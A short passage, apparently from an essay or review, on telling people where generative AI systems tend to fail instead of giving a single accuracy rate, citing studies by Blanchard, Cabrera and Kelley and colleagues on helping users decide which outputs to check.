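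A general warning, like an overall accuracy rate, can't help people choose which outputs to check. Blanchard and colleagues consider it more promising to tell people where a system tends to fail. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where the AI tended to fail helped people detect errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task.

Kelley and colleagues asked survey respondents what else they would like to know about generative AI. Some wanted to know how to check its results quickly, and others how often it is wrong. One asked, "What categories are more reliable?" An answer to that would be more useful than a single error rate, because people have little time for checking and could use the answer to decide where to spend it.
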